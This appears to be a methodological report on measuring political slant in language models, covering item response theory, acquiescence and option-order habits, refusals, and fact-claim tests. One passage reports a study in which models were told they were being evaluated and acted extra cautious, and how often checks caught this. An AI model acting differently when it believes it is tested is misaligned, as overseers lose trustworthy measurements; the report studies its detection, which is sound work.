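Test makers looking for differential item functioning (DIF) usually match test takers on their total score on the test itself. Matching models this way on a political test works when a few items are faulty, but it fails when the slant affects all of them.

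Suppose, again for illustration, that a test has 40 equally hard political questions, and the true answer to every one favors the right. Models in the reference group get 70% of them right, for an average score of 28. Models in the focal group are just as able, but a slant against the right lowers their chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points on every question, so they get 60%, for an average score of 24.

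Matching on the total compares a focal model that has 24 correct answers with a reference model that also has 24. Both got 60% of the questions right, and since the items are equally hard, both had a 60% chance of getting each one right. No item shows a difference between the groups, so the analysis finds no slant, and the focal group's lower average looks like lower ability.

Comparing models with the same score on matched non-political questions reveals the problem. Suppose both groups average 30 out of 40 on those questions. Among models that scored 30, one group scores 70% on every political item and the other scores 60%.

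The formula for the item curve shows why no cleverer analysis of the same 40 items would help. With a term δ for the disadvantage of the focal group, the log-odds of a correct answer are

a(θ − b) + δ

Lowering θ by some amount c has exactly the same effect as setting δ to −ac. In the example, 70% is 0.85 in log-odds and 60% is 0.41. With a = 1, the focal group either has equal ability and a disadvantage of 0.44 on every item, or it has no disadvantage and 0.44 less ability. Both descriptions predict the same answers. (If items differ in discrimination, the slant is perfectly hidden only when δ is proportional to a. A flat ten-point loss on items of varying difficulty would leave faint traces.)

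Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, conclude that DIF cannot be separated from a real difference between the groups without further assumptions. Their method assumes that the true description is the one with the least total DIF. If all items have the same discrimination, this is guaranteed to work when more than half of them are free of DIF. Here it would wrongly choose the description with no DIF. Leaving out the item under study does not help, because the other 39 have the same loss. Removing suspicious items and starting again does not help either, because none looks suspicious.

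*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports the same difficulty in safety tests. Models were told that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, and their answers were then checked for patterns that were improbable for a model of the estimated ability. This check flagged at least 90% of runs when the extra caution applied only to some requests, but 35% when it applied to every request, compared with 10% of ordinary models. Comparing a model's score with its earlier score on the same benchmark caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution.

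A test is less vulnerable if the true answer suits the right on some items and the left on others. Suppose there are 20 of each, and the focal group scores 70% on items that suit the left but loses ten points on those that suit the right, scoring 60%. Its average total is 26. Reference models with the same total get about 65% on both kinds, so the focal group appears five points worse on one kind and five points better on the other. The ten-point contrast is still visible, but without an outside score the analyst cannot tell whether slant lowered the focal group's scores on items that suit the right, raised them on items that suit the left, or did some of both.

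### The risk of adjusting too much

The main objection to matching models on ability is that it can remove a real effect. For example, post-training can make a model's answers more slanted by changing the slant itself. It can also do so by improving the model's understanding of the items, which reduces attenuation and lets an existing slant show up in the answers. Both changes affect what users see, but matching on ability removes the second from the comparison.

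Suppose a base model understands half the items and would lean 4 points left if it understood them all. Its measured lean is 2. After post-training it understands 90% of them and would lean 8 points at full understanding, so its measured lean is 7.2. Users see an increase of 5.2 points. If both versions understood half the items, the increase would be 2 points, and if both understood 90%, it would be 3.6. The adjusted effect is smaller, and its size depends on the level of ability at which the versions are compared. (These figures, and those in the next example, are illustrative.)

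Matching can also create a false effect. In a hypothetical set of four models, good pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text) and post-training each add 10 points of ability. The better pretraining data also happens to add 5 points of left lean, while post-training adds none.

| Pretraining | Post-trained? | Ability | Left lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | Yes | 10 | 0 |
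| Good | No | 10 | 5 |
| Good | Yes | 20 | 5 |

The two post-trained models lean left by 2.5 points on average, and so do the two without post-training, which correctly suggests that post-training has no effect on the lean. Only two of the four models have equal ability, and the post-trained one leans 5 points less than the other. A researcher who compared only this pair because their ability matched would wrongly conclude that post-training reduces left-wing slant. The model without post-training needed better pretraining to reach the same ability, and the data used for that pretraining produced the lean.

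Real models could easily behave like this. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the political stances in open models' training data correlated strongly with the models' behaviour. The correlation was already present in most base models and persisted after post-training. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* found that post-training mostly increased accuracy on the paper's prediction task and sometimes reversed the direction of the bias on a question, such as one about stay-at-home parenting.

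*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which post-trained models score further left than base models. The raw scores do not show whether post-training changed the slant or whether the base models' scores understated a slant that was already there.

Leaving ability out of the comparison can also mislead. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then gave single-letter answers to safety questions too, and an automated judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Anyone who saw only those labels would have thought that training on science questions had made the models dangerous.

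I think the objection is right about the claim that post-training changes what users see, and that a researcher testing this claim should not match on ability. A researcher testing the narrower claim that post-training changes the slant itself has to account for ability, but can design the test to avoid the false effect. The researcher should compare each post-trained model with its own base model, which holds pretraining equal. In the table, both of these comparisons correctly give zero. The researcher can then check how much of any change appears on items that both versions understood. When comparing developers, matching on ability measured before post-training is safer, if the base models are available.

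Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which causal explanation is true, so they have to rely on what they know about how the AI models were trained. Hutchinson and Mitchell cite modern work in which two different causal models fit the same data equally well, and they quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi making a similar point about human tests in 1961.

Researchers should report both adjusted and unadjusted results whenever the groups differ in ability, or when the factor that separates the groups may have changed ability. For developers A and B, they would report a raw gap of four points, an adjusted gap of zero, and the models' comprehension scores. If every model from one developer is more capable than every model from the other, there are no equally capable models to compare, and an adjusted figure would be an extrapolation. Researchers can then support only the raw gap and the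 ability scores with their data.

### How closely benchmarks track capability

How much an adjustment matters depends on how strongly the score is related to ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this relationship for a wide range of safety tests. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. It calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with each benchmark scored so that a higher result meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

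The results for bias tests varied widely:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| BBQ, scenes with enough information to answer | 76.8% |
| Winogender | 75.6% |
| Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous scenes | −37.3% |

More capable models did better on the half of BBQ where the scene contains the answer, which is mostly a reading test, and tended to do worse on the half where it does not. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the first half as evidence of safety. They class correlations below 40% as low, but I would not read the −37.3% on the second half as showing that capability hardly matters. With 26 independent models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time, so there are too few data to conclude much either way. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test is good, since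 random scores would have one too.

Later studies have found both strong and weak relationships. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found more implicit stereotyping in models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a site where people vote for the better of two answers. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and scores from the same site. These votes are a questionable measure of ability, because companies train models to give answers that people prefer. The site's scores had a 62.1% correlation with the capability score in Ren and colleagues' data.

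Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a good example of reporting adjusted and unadjusted results side by side. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on safety benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They advise researchers who adjust for capability to say what their measure omits, which here includes planning and tool use.

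The choice of metric strongly affected how closely safety scores tracked capability. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether models can tell safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. In another benchmark, AgentHarm, a model that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the study, had the best score.

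Even after adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a larger set of 41 models, those with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on their developer. Claims about "equally able models" need this kind of evidence, although most developers in the set contributed only a few models.

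Comparing only a few models can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores in their first seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

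## Separating positions from answering habits on opinion questionnaires

Researchers can find a model's answering habits by asking for the same opinion in more than one way. They cannot do it by counting mistakes, because opinion items have no right answers. A model that answers from habit responds the same way to a statement and its opposite, instead of accepting one and rejecting the other based on their content. To use this method, researchers need to know each item's keying, which is the political side an "agree" answer counts towards.

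### How a habit turns into slant

Suppose a questionnaire has 20 statements, and agreement counts as left-wing on 14 of them and right-wing on 6. A model agrees 70% of the time, whatever the statement is. (The numbers in this section's "suppose" examples are invented.) On average, it gives 14 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.3 = 11.6 left-wing answers and 8.4 right-wing ones. On a scale from −1 (all left-wing) to 1 (all right-wing), it scores (8.4 − 11.6)/20 = −0.16, which looks mildly left-wing even though the model hasn't taken a position on anything.

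The false slant is the product of two imbalances. The model agrees 40 percentage points more often than it disagrees, and the share of left-keyed statements is 40 points higher than the share of right-keyed ones, so the false slant is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With ten statements of each kind, the second imbalance is zero, so even a strong habit of agreeing produces no false slant.

Balanced keying does not undo attenuation. Suppose a model would score −0.6 if it answered every item from content, but it does so on only half the items and agrees with the rest. It scores −0.3 on a balanced questionnaire. On the 14–6 questionnaire it scores −0.5, which is closer to −0.6 only because the agreeing habit pushes the score left. A right-wing model that would score +0.6 from content, with the same habit, would score only +0.1.

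The balance also has to hold within each topic. For *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote a questionnaire of 105 statements about American politics. Agreement counts as left-wing on 53 statements and right-wing on 52. But it counts as left-wing on all seven statements about healthcare and right-wing on all seven about marriage, divorce and sex. A respondent that agreed with everything would look moderate overall, liberal on healthcare and conservative on marriage. Plenty of voters hold that combination of views, so readers might not suspect that the result came from a habit of agreeing.

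Keying is partly a matter of judgement. The same list counts it as left-wing to agree that migrants who are allowed to remain should be grateful, which is probably a mistake. In *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently labelled the political direction of 89 statements. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The social axis of the Political Compass has unbalanced keying. A respondent who disagreed with every item should score about 4.4 points libertarian, slightly further out than the average chatbot in Rozado's study. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the social coordinate, but unbalanced keying doesn't explain the whole finding. The larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested still leaned libertarian on balanced social items, and chatbots also land on the left of the economic axis, where the keying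 is even.

### Splitting the answers of one model

Questionnaires that include both kinds of item allow researchers to estimate the habit as well as cancel it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat every answer as a sum of the respondent's trait, its habit and some noise. On forward-keyed items, agreement counts towards the high end of the trait, and on reverse-keyed items it counts towards the low end. If the midpoint of the answer scale is m, the average answers to the two kinds of item are

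F = trait + habit

R = 2m − trait + habit

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the habit moves them in the same direction. Solving for each gives

trait = m + (F − R)/2

habit = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a political questionnaire has answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), so the midpoint m is 3, and agreeing with a forward-keyed item is the right-wing answer. A model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its slant, the trait being measured, is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, slightly right of centre. Its answering habit is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8, a strong pull towards agreeing.

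A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2 and call the model firmly right-wing, while one who used only the reverse items would recode 3.4 as 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and call the same model mildly left-wing.

The formulas assume that the model understands both the original and the reversed statements. Suppose a model has a true position of 4 but reads every reversed statement as if it were the original. Then F and R are both 4, the estimated trait is 3, and the estimated habit is 1. Misreading the reversed statements gives the same result as a habit of agreeing. The calculation shows that the answers don't follow the content, but researchers need a separate comprehension test to find out why.

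### Habits in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, 46 of them open-weight, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire measures five traits, including extraversion and neuroticism, and has roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each.

People who agreed more with the forward items (F) tended to agree less with the reverse items (R), with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that gave high answers to "I worry about things" also tended to give high answers to "I keep my cool".

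If traits and habits are independent, habit accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of 0.68 gives 84%, and the human correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Across the five traits, the share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out reduced the correlations only a little.

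The researchers checked whether trouble with negation could explain this by removing the reverse items that contain a negation. The correlations hardly changed, so negated wording does not explain the pattern, though models may still misread reversed statements that have no "not" in them.

Larger open models tended to have slightly weaker answering habits, but the relationship was not significant for any trait. Across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the strength of the habit and the logarithm of size was between −0.14 and −0.25. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had weaker habits than the open ones. Their typical habit was no stronger than a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as strong on openness and extraversion. Some models tended toward the high end of the scale and others toward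 the low end, so no standard correction would suit them all.

Internal consistency, the usual evidence that a questionnaire measures something, was misleading for the models. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers to different items in a scale go together. On scales where agreement nearly always counted in the same direction, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would call excellent. On balanced scales, they were around zero or below. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the models' consistency fell as the share of reverse-scored items rose (a correlation of −0.95). A high alpha on a political questionnaire where agreement nearly always counts in the same direction is therefore no evidence that a model has a political position.

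How much of this applies to politics is uncertain. Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, and many of their items are about things that models do not do, such as going to parties. A model has more basis for answering a question about rent control. No published study seems to have repeated the calculation with political statements.

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so it does not cover a lean that all models share. Suppose ten models all have a position of 2 on the five-point scale, a full point left of centre, and answering habits that range from −0.5 to +0.5. Habit accounts for all of the variation between them, yet they all lean left. If political questionnaires work like personality ones, the most doubtful claims are those that rank one model as further left than another. The claim that chatbots as a group lean left is safer, particularly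 since habits that run in both directions partly cancel in an average.

### Reversed political statements

Two studies of political statements are close to replications, and both support the claim about the group. Faulborn and colleagues took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-4 write a politically opposite version of each. They put the statements to 11 models with ten introductions. For each side's statements, they subtracted the share a model rejected from the share it accepted. The model's score was half the difference between the results for the right and the left. As in the trait formula, a model that accepts every statement therefore scores zero.

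The models trained to follow instructions still leaned left, though none was extreme, and GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre. No model was clearly on the right. The base models were around zero.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that one model wrote balanced text in response to all 84 open-ended political prompts, and suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing models to choose between fixed options. But nine of the ten introductions that Faulborn and colleagues used let the model answer in its own words, and the lean remained. Forced choices may explain the lean in some models, but they can't be the full explanation.

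Some of the reversed statements in the Faulborn study are not really opposites of the originals, which weakens the study. One original statement praises a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. The reversed version praises a democratic leader who works well with parliament and answers to the people. Nearly everyone in a democracy would accept the second, including most conservatives. The study also reports that GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and that the government should do more to provide for everyone. That might be a habit of agreeing, but many supporters of a welfare state believe both.

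*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used more careful reversals. The researchers collected 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, and native speakers wrote two reversed versions of each, one with a "not" and one with a changed verb or adjective. Six models were asked about every version, 30 times per prompt. Consistency was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and −1 means the answer always switches when the statement is reversed. On the versions with "not", six students who answered a sample of 50 statements scored −0.69, while the best models scored −0.36. On paraphrases, where 1 is perfect, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89, close to the students' 0.90. A model can evidently be very stable when a statement's meaning stays the same and still do badly when the meaning is reversed.

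These results bear on why small models lean less, as Llama 2 7B did in the German test by Exler and colleagues. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, the same model scored only −0.11 on statements with "not" and 0.52 on paraphrases. The two studies used different statements and prompts, but we would expect such scores if the small model answers from content much less often than larger models do. This makes attenuation a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

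Voting-advice statements also have a keying problem, because left-wing and centrist parties agreed with more of them than right-wing parties did. A respondent that always agrees therefore matches the left and centre best. To address this, Ceron and colleagues looked separately at the statements that models rejected. A habit of disagreeing would match the right on those statements, but all the models still matched left-wing parties best. For Llama 2 70B, the match was 10% with left-wing parties and 2.5% with right-wing ones. The researchers counted only statements on which a model's answers passed every consistency test. This makes the lean much harder to dismiss as a habit, but it also means that each model's result is based on a different set of statements, probably favouring topics on which the model's positions are firm.

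### Words, verdicts and the order of options

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Models' answering habits vary more. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly prefer "yes" and others "no". Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found two models that voted No on 83–94% of Swiss referendums, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative.

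Even the direction of an answering habit can be misread. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The published counts don't support this. When the question named both options, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first, such as "valid", 2,915 times out of 3,394. If it had been consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,915 times. It did so only 1,390 times, less often than consistency required. Braun compared the 1,390 with the 479 times the model had chosen the second option, but answering "no" to the "disagree" question corresponds to choosing the first.

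A better check is to combine the answers to the two questions. A model that answers from content will answer "yes" to exactly one of them, so "yes" should make up half of its answers. In Braun's English data, four of the five models leaned towards "yes", which made up 60–65% of their answers, while GPT-4o had hardly any lean, at 49%.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates three reasons a model can favor "yes" regardless of its view: a preference for the word itself, for its place in the order of options, or for affirming whatever the question proposes. The study gave ten recent models 20 moral dilemmas, asking both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. It varied the order of the options and also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

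Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores mean a pull towards "no". About three quarters of this pull was due to the word "no" itself, and the rest to a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed to have almost no answering habits on the yes–no questions, scoring −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question asked. An aversion to the word "yes" may have hidden this pull on the yes–no questions. Reasoning weakened many of these habits but did not reliably remove them.

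This is less of a problem for a slant score, because averaging over a question and its opposite cancels the effect of all these habits on the estimated position, whichever habit is responsible. In Huang's study, positions calculated this way agreed well with those the models stated in their own words (a typical correlation of 0.87). Telling the habits apart matters more to a researcher who measures a habit in one format and wants to correct for it in another.

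Such a correction is risky for another reason, which is that habits have most effect when a model is undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve. If θ is the model's position on an issue, h the strength of the habit and s how gradually the answer changes with the position, the probability of a favourable answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ ± h)/s))

with a plus when the habit favours that answer and a minus when it opposes it. Suppose h = 0.4 and s = 0.3. For an undecided model (θ = 0), the two probabilities are 0.79 and 0.21, a difference of 58 percentage points. For a model firmly in favour (θ = 1), they are 0.99 and 0.88, a difference of 11 points. The same model will therefore seem to have a strong habit on one questionnaire and a weak one on another, depending on how many issues leave it undecided.

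Option order needs the same treatment as keying. In Huang's yes–no questions, the two Google models favoured the first option and the Claude models with a sizeable preference favoured the last. Reversing the order on every item isn't enough. Meyer and colleagues tried it, and the models' consistency still depended almost entirely on keying. Researchers should instead put each statement and its opposite to the model in both orders. Suppose the original statement is right-wing and a model agrees with the four versions this often:

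| Version | "Agree" printed first | "Disagree" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Original (agreeing is right-wing) | 50% | 40% |
| Opposite (agreeing is left-wing) | 80% | 70% |

The model agrees with the original statement 45% of the time on average and with its opposite 75% of the time. Half the difference, 15 points, is its lean to the left. Its average agreement across all four versions is 60%, which is 10 points above 50% because it tends to agree with whatever statement it is given. It agrees 65% of the time when "agree" is listed first and 55% when it is listed last, so its preference for the first option adds or subtracts 5 points. A researcher who used only the original statement with "agree" listed first would have got 50% and wrongly concluded that the model was neutral.

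### Counting contradictions

Average scores don't show how often a model contradicts itself, so it helps to count each type of answer pair too. Suppose a model responds to 100 pairs of opposite statements. It consistently takes the left-wing side in 45 pairs and the right-wing side in 15, accepts both statements in 30, and rejects both in 10. Its score over all the pairs is (15 − 45)/100 = −0.30, because the two answers in each contradictory pair cancel out. Over the 60 consistent pairs, its score is (15 − 45)/60 = −0.50.

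Contradictory answers offer a way to tell moderate models from guessing ones, however strongly the answers are worded. A model that answers at random contradicts itself on half the pairs, and accepts both statements about as often as it rejects both. A moderate model that understands the statements should rarely contradict itself and should take each side about equally often. The model here accepts both statements three times as often as it rejects both, which points to a habit of agreeing.

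I would report both scores, because neither is obviously the true slant. The lower one covers the whole questionnaire, while the higher one covers only the issues on which the model has a consistent position and leaves out those that are hardest for the model.

Two precautions make the count easier to interpret. Researchers should give the same pairs to people, because a person can reasonably reject both "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall". The students in the study by Ceron and colleagues were well short of perfect consistency. Researchers should also ask the model, separately, whether the two statements contradict each other. If it can't tell, its contradictory answers may reflect poor reading of reversed statements rather than a habit.

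### When the model does not answer

Many questionnaires force a model to choose a side. Wachter and colleagues instead let six models respond freely to their 105 statements, and had another model classify each response as one of four levels of agreement or as "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 gave no clear stance 92.55% of the time, and a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave none 55.02% of the time. They conclude that off-the-shelf models are much less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested.

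The analysis has two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to avoid each statement, using the item curve from the start of this report with θ as the tendency to avoid. The second uses only the answers that take a stance to place the model on a left-right scale. It is better to keep the stages separate because a combined score cannot distinguish a model that avoids politics from one that gives moderate answers.

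The paper misprints the first-stage formula, giving the probability of avoiding item i as exp(x)/(1 − exp(x)), where x = αᵢ(θ − βᵢ). The denominator should be 1 + exp(x). With x = 1, the printed formula gives −1.58, which cannot be a probability, while the correct one gives 0.73. The second-stage formula has the same error. The researchers fitted both stages with standard software, so the misprints probably did not affect the estimates.

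The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The 630 responses to each item come from only six models, each answering 105 times, and repeated answers from one model do not count as separate respondents. Four of the six are versions that the researchers trained to be liberal or conservative. The two ordinary models scored between these partisan versions, which is weak evidence that they are balanced. ChatGPT also took a stance on only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run, so there is very little evidence for its position on the left–right scale.

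A non-answer could also reflect neutrality, a policy of avoiding politics that the developer trained into the model, or a failure to understand the statement. Wachter and colleagues gave their sorting model no middle option, arguing that people use middle options for too many different reasons. But a response that carefully weighs both sides then presumably has to go under "prefer not to answer", along with flat refusals and confused replies. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, avoids this by coding refusals separately from neutral or ambivalent responses.

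Policy is the most likely explanation for ChatGPT 3.5's non-answers. After the researchers trained it on a small set of partisan examples, its rate of non-answers fell from 92.55% to 0.42% in the liberal version and 1.66% in the conservative one. So little training is unlikely to have taught it to understand the statements. The small Llama's rate also fell, to 3.54% and 12.56%, but this is weaker evidence, because a model can learn to take sides without learning to understand the statements. In the Political Compass study by Debevc and colleagues, a model of similar size took sides readily but did no better than chance when it had to follow a role.

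The pattern of non-answers across items can also help. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine recent models, which failed to give a valid answer 13.32% of the time. The rate was between 25% and 36% on items about extraversion and below 3.4% on items about dominance or moral disengagement. The models seem to have avoided questions about having a social life, which do not apply to them, more than questions about morally objectionable views. DeepSeek V3.2 gave no valid answer about 38% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only about 2% of the time, so comparing only their valid answers would mean comparing them on quite different sets of items.

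A model that refuses one side of an issue more often than the other is slanted in what it provides, even if everything it writes is balanced. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), 11 models refused only 790 requests, about 1% of the total, but they declined the "con" side of an issue 2.86 times as often as the "pro" side. Three models accounted for 84% of the refusals.

Refusals also make the slant score uncertain. Suppose a model gives 50 left-wing answers and 20 right-wing ones to 100 statements and refuses the other 30. Ignoring the refusals gives a score of −0.43, and counting them as neutral gives −0.30. If the model would have given right-wing answers to all 30, its score would be zero, and if it would have given left-wing answers, −0.60. The gap between these last two scores is always twice the refusal rate. For ChatGPT 3.5 in the study by Wachter and colleagues, the gap would be 1.85 on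 a scale from −1 to 1, so we can tell almost nothing from its answers about how it would score if it had to take a side every time.

Which figure to use depends on the claim. If the claim is about what users see, researchers can reasonably count a refusal as neutral, since it takes no stance, as long as the model refuses both sides equally. If the claim is about the positions a model would take if it answered everything, they should report the whole range. They can then narrow down the reason for the refusals by checking whether the model also refuses the opposite statement, whether it answers a non-political statement with the same wording and difficulty, and whether it can explain what the refused statement proposes. A model that refuses both sides equally and passes the other two checks is probably following an even-handed policy. A model that can't explain the statement may not have understood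 it.

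## Using questions that have right answers

When a question has a right answer, researchers can count a model's errors and check which side they favour. On a test of factual claims, weak ability leads to more errors, while slant makes the errors favour one side. An impartial model that knows little will accept false claims and reject true ones about equally often for both sides. A left-leaning model will tend to accept false claims that suit the left and reject true claims that suit the right. The comparison is fair only if the claims that suit the left and those that suit the right are otherwise alike.

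### Matching the claims

A claim suits a side if that side's supporters would want to use it in an argument. Such claims are easiest to collect from politicians or social media, but the share that are true differs between the sides. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) compared news links on Twitter using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites from 0 to 100. In a random sample of tweets, the middle half of the scores ran from 80 to 100 for left-leaning outlets and from 30 to 69.5 for right-leaning ones. Fact-checkers' archives have a similar imbalance. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that the false statements American fact-checkers had reviewed leaned further right than the true ones.

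Suppose an impartial model labels 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims as true, whichever side they favor. (The numbers in this section's "suppose" examples are invented.) If 70% of the claims favoring the left and 30% of those favoring the right are true, the model will label 62% of the first set and 38% of the second as true, a 24-point gap even though it has no slant. Researchers can avoid this by making half the claims on each side true and by calculating the results for true and false claims separately.

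It is harder to make the claims that suit the left and the right equally difficult. They are more likely to be equally difficult if they come from the same kind of official statistics, use the same sentence structure and concern equally well-known events. Reversing a claim to make it false usually changes the side it suits. If crime rose by 5% under a left-wing government, the true claim suits the right, but a false claim that crime fell suits the left. A false claim that crime rose by 50% still suits the right. Models may find a wrong direction easier to spot than a wrong number, so both sides need the same mix of these errors. Each topic also needs as many claims that suit the left as claims that suit the right. Otherwise, a model that knows more about climate than about immigration could look slanted.

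In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems by changing one word in a claim while keeping the fact the same. They swapped a term in German claims for a more politically loaded one, for example "social contributions" for "mandatory contributions". Two annotators kept only the 930 of 3,677 pairs that stated the same fact. Six models then judged whether each version was true. Judgemental words, such as "dirt slingers" for coal power plants, affected the verdicts more than the political direction of the wording did. A few models showed some political bias, and telling them to be objective did not reliably reduce it.

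The annotators, most of whom were on the economic left, agreed only weakly on which side a word suited. Their agreement was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Noisy labels shrink any measured difference between left-wing and right-wing wording, so the political effect may be larger than measured.

Tests of reasoning avoid disputes about facts, because an argument can be valid even if its premises are false. For *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, Gubelmann and Karray (2025) wrote pairs of arguments with the same logic and opposite political conclusions. One argument concludes that Nikki Haley is a better politician than Kamala Harris from the premise that every Republican politician is better than every Democratic one. The invalid version changes "better" to "taller" in the premise. Across 16 model configurations, performance was unreliable and generally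 favoured the left, and in English this bias persisted in all the experimental settings. This is good evidence of slant in judging arguments, but it is little help in assessing how models handle the political facts that fact-checkers need.

### Who decides what is true

An answer key could come from fact-checkers, but they often disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, report that human fact-checkers agreed 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 social media posts. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) point out in *Yesterday's News* that experts disagree even about what counts as misinformation. Many data sets also label whole publishers instead of single claims. These labels don't suit a slant test, because an unreliable site publishes some true stories, and a model that correctly accepts one would lose a mark.

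An unfair answer key can create a false slant or hide a real one. Suppose a model calls 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones true, whichever side they favour, but the key wrongly marks some true claims that favour the right as false. If these make up 20% of the right-favouring claims marked false, the model will seem to accept 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 84 = 29.6% of false claims that favour the right, compared with 16% of those that favour the left. The key's bias against the right therefore makes the model look biased towards it. A left-leaning model that rejected the mislabelled claims would agree with the key and look fairer than it is.

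Official statistics, election results and voting records are safer sources for the answer key. Reviewers from both sides should check whether each claim is true and which side it favors. Researchers should then publish the results with and without the claims the reviewers disagree on. Discarding the disputed claims entirely would leave mostly easy ones, on which a capable model makes too few errors to reveal a slant.

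### Sensitivity and criterion

Even with well-matched claims, an accuracy score hides the direction of the errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two. It assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence of truth, and that the model says "true" when the evidence passes a threshold. H is the share of true claims that the model calls true, and F is the share of false claims that it calls true. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

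d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the model tells true from false, and is zero if it can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model says "true". It is negative for a credulous model and positive for a sceptical one.

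The table shows two invented models, each tested on equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Model and claims | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, left-suiting | 0.84 | 0.31 | 76.5% | 1.49 | −0.25 |
| Model A, right-suiting | 0.69 | 0.16 | 76.5% | 1.49 | +0.25 |
| Model B, left-suiting | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0 |
| Model B, right-suiting | 0.69 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0 |

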